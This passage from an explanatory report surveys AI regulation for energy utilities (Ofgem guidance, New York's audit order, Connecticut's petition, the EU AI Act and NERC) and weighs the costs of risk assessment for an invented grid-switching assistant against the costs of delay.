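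In May 2025, Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, good-practice guidance for safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable AI. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but companies' existing licence, safety and network-security duties still apply.

Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on utilities' use of AI in their operations. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, which asked utilities about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. New York's order followed on September 17. It covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. WXXI News reports that the first filings are due within 60 days, in mid-November, and that the commission will use them to decide what rules it needs.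 The order requires a report, so a utility could comply without having done a good assessment.

WSHU reports that Connecticut's petition asks for more detail, including how much human oversight each system has, what protocols govern it and which outside vendors are involved. The petition cites statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). It is a request to the state's regulator and doesn't yet bind any utility.

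| Law or guidance | Status in October 2026 | Does it reach version 1? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure category | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Arguably |
| NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Yes |
| NERC reliability standards | Mandatory | Probably not the assistant, but perhaps its documents |
| Ofgem guidance | Voluntary | Yes |
| New York order | Mandatory reports twice a year | Yes, but only for reporting |
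| Other US state commissions | No formal guidance as of August 2026 | No |

An operator can also face a lawsuit without breaking any of these rules. Mondaq lists negligent oversight, testing or validation as a possible basis for a claim after an AI failure, and warns that standard insurance policies may exclude AI-related losses. In court, the decision record could help the operator by showing that it took care, or hurt the operator by showing that it knew about a danger. Lawyers may therefore want vaguer wording, but if the record omits the danger, engineers won't get the warning, and the operator would still have to explain why it hadn't considered something so obvious.

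### Paperwork and delay

Many engineers suspect that assessments produce files nobody reads. The 17 US government assessments that never evaluated the level of risk suggest they are partly right. EPRI's toolkit could make this worse because it will use language models to help with intake and draft documentation. A company could then produce a well-written risk file without anyone having thought about the risk. EPRI wants people to keep authority over important decisions, but that helps only if they consider the risks themselves before signing.

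A simple way to check an assessment is to see whether it changed anything. In the invented case, it led the operator to add a network checker, show the source of each step, check pasted emails and remove version 2's write access. If a team had held the same workshops and ended up with the supplier's original design, the director should ask whether the design was unusually good or the participants were reluctant to criticise it.

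Delay also has drawbacks. In the October 2025 survey cited by POWER, 96 percent of energy executives called AI a strategic focus for their companies, although many of the companies were still at an early stage. Suppose the invented assistant saves 4,000 hours a year, and marking diagrams and practising by hand use up 800 of them. A six-month delay then loses the operator 1,600 hours of net savings. If the workshops and tests take another 1,000 hours of staff time, the total is 2,600 hours, or nearly ten months of net savings. Some engineers may also turn to a public chatbot while they wait.

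The full process would be excessive for a tool that summarises staff meetings, which might need only a half-hour form confirming what data it reads and who sees the result. A chatbot that answers billing questions might need one workshop, a privacy review and a few hundred test questions. The switching assistant needs the full process because a mistake could kill someone. EPRI's planned method similarly adapts a stable set of questions to the possible consequences and to the system's autonomy, access and write permission.

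Matching the depth of the analysis to the possible consequences addresses most of the complaint about delay, but only if the initial classification is right. A sponsor in a hurry could describe the switching assistant as a document tool and be given only the half-hour form, so the control-room manager attends the intake meeting and can reject the classification. The manager doesn't need to understand language models to see that someone will operate a disconnector based on the document.

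Smaller utilities may not have the staff for a full assessment. CISA has ended six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026), and even EPRI's lowest membership level costs $30,000 over two years. A small utility can use the half-hour form for its low-consequence tools. For switching plans, it could wait for EPRI's toolkit or share an assessment with neighbouring utilities, but each utility would still have to check its own documents, permissions and crews.
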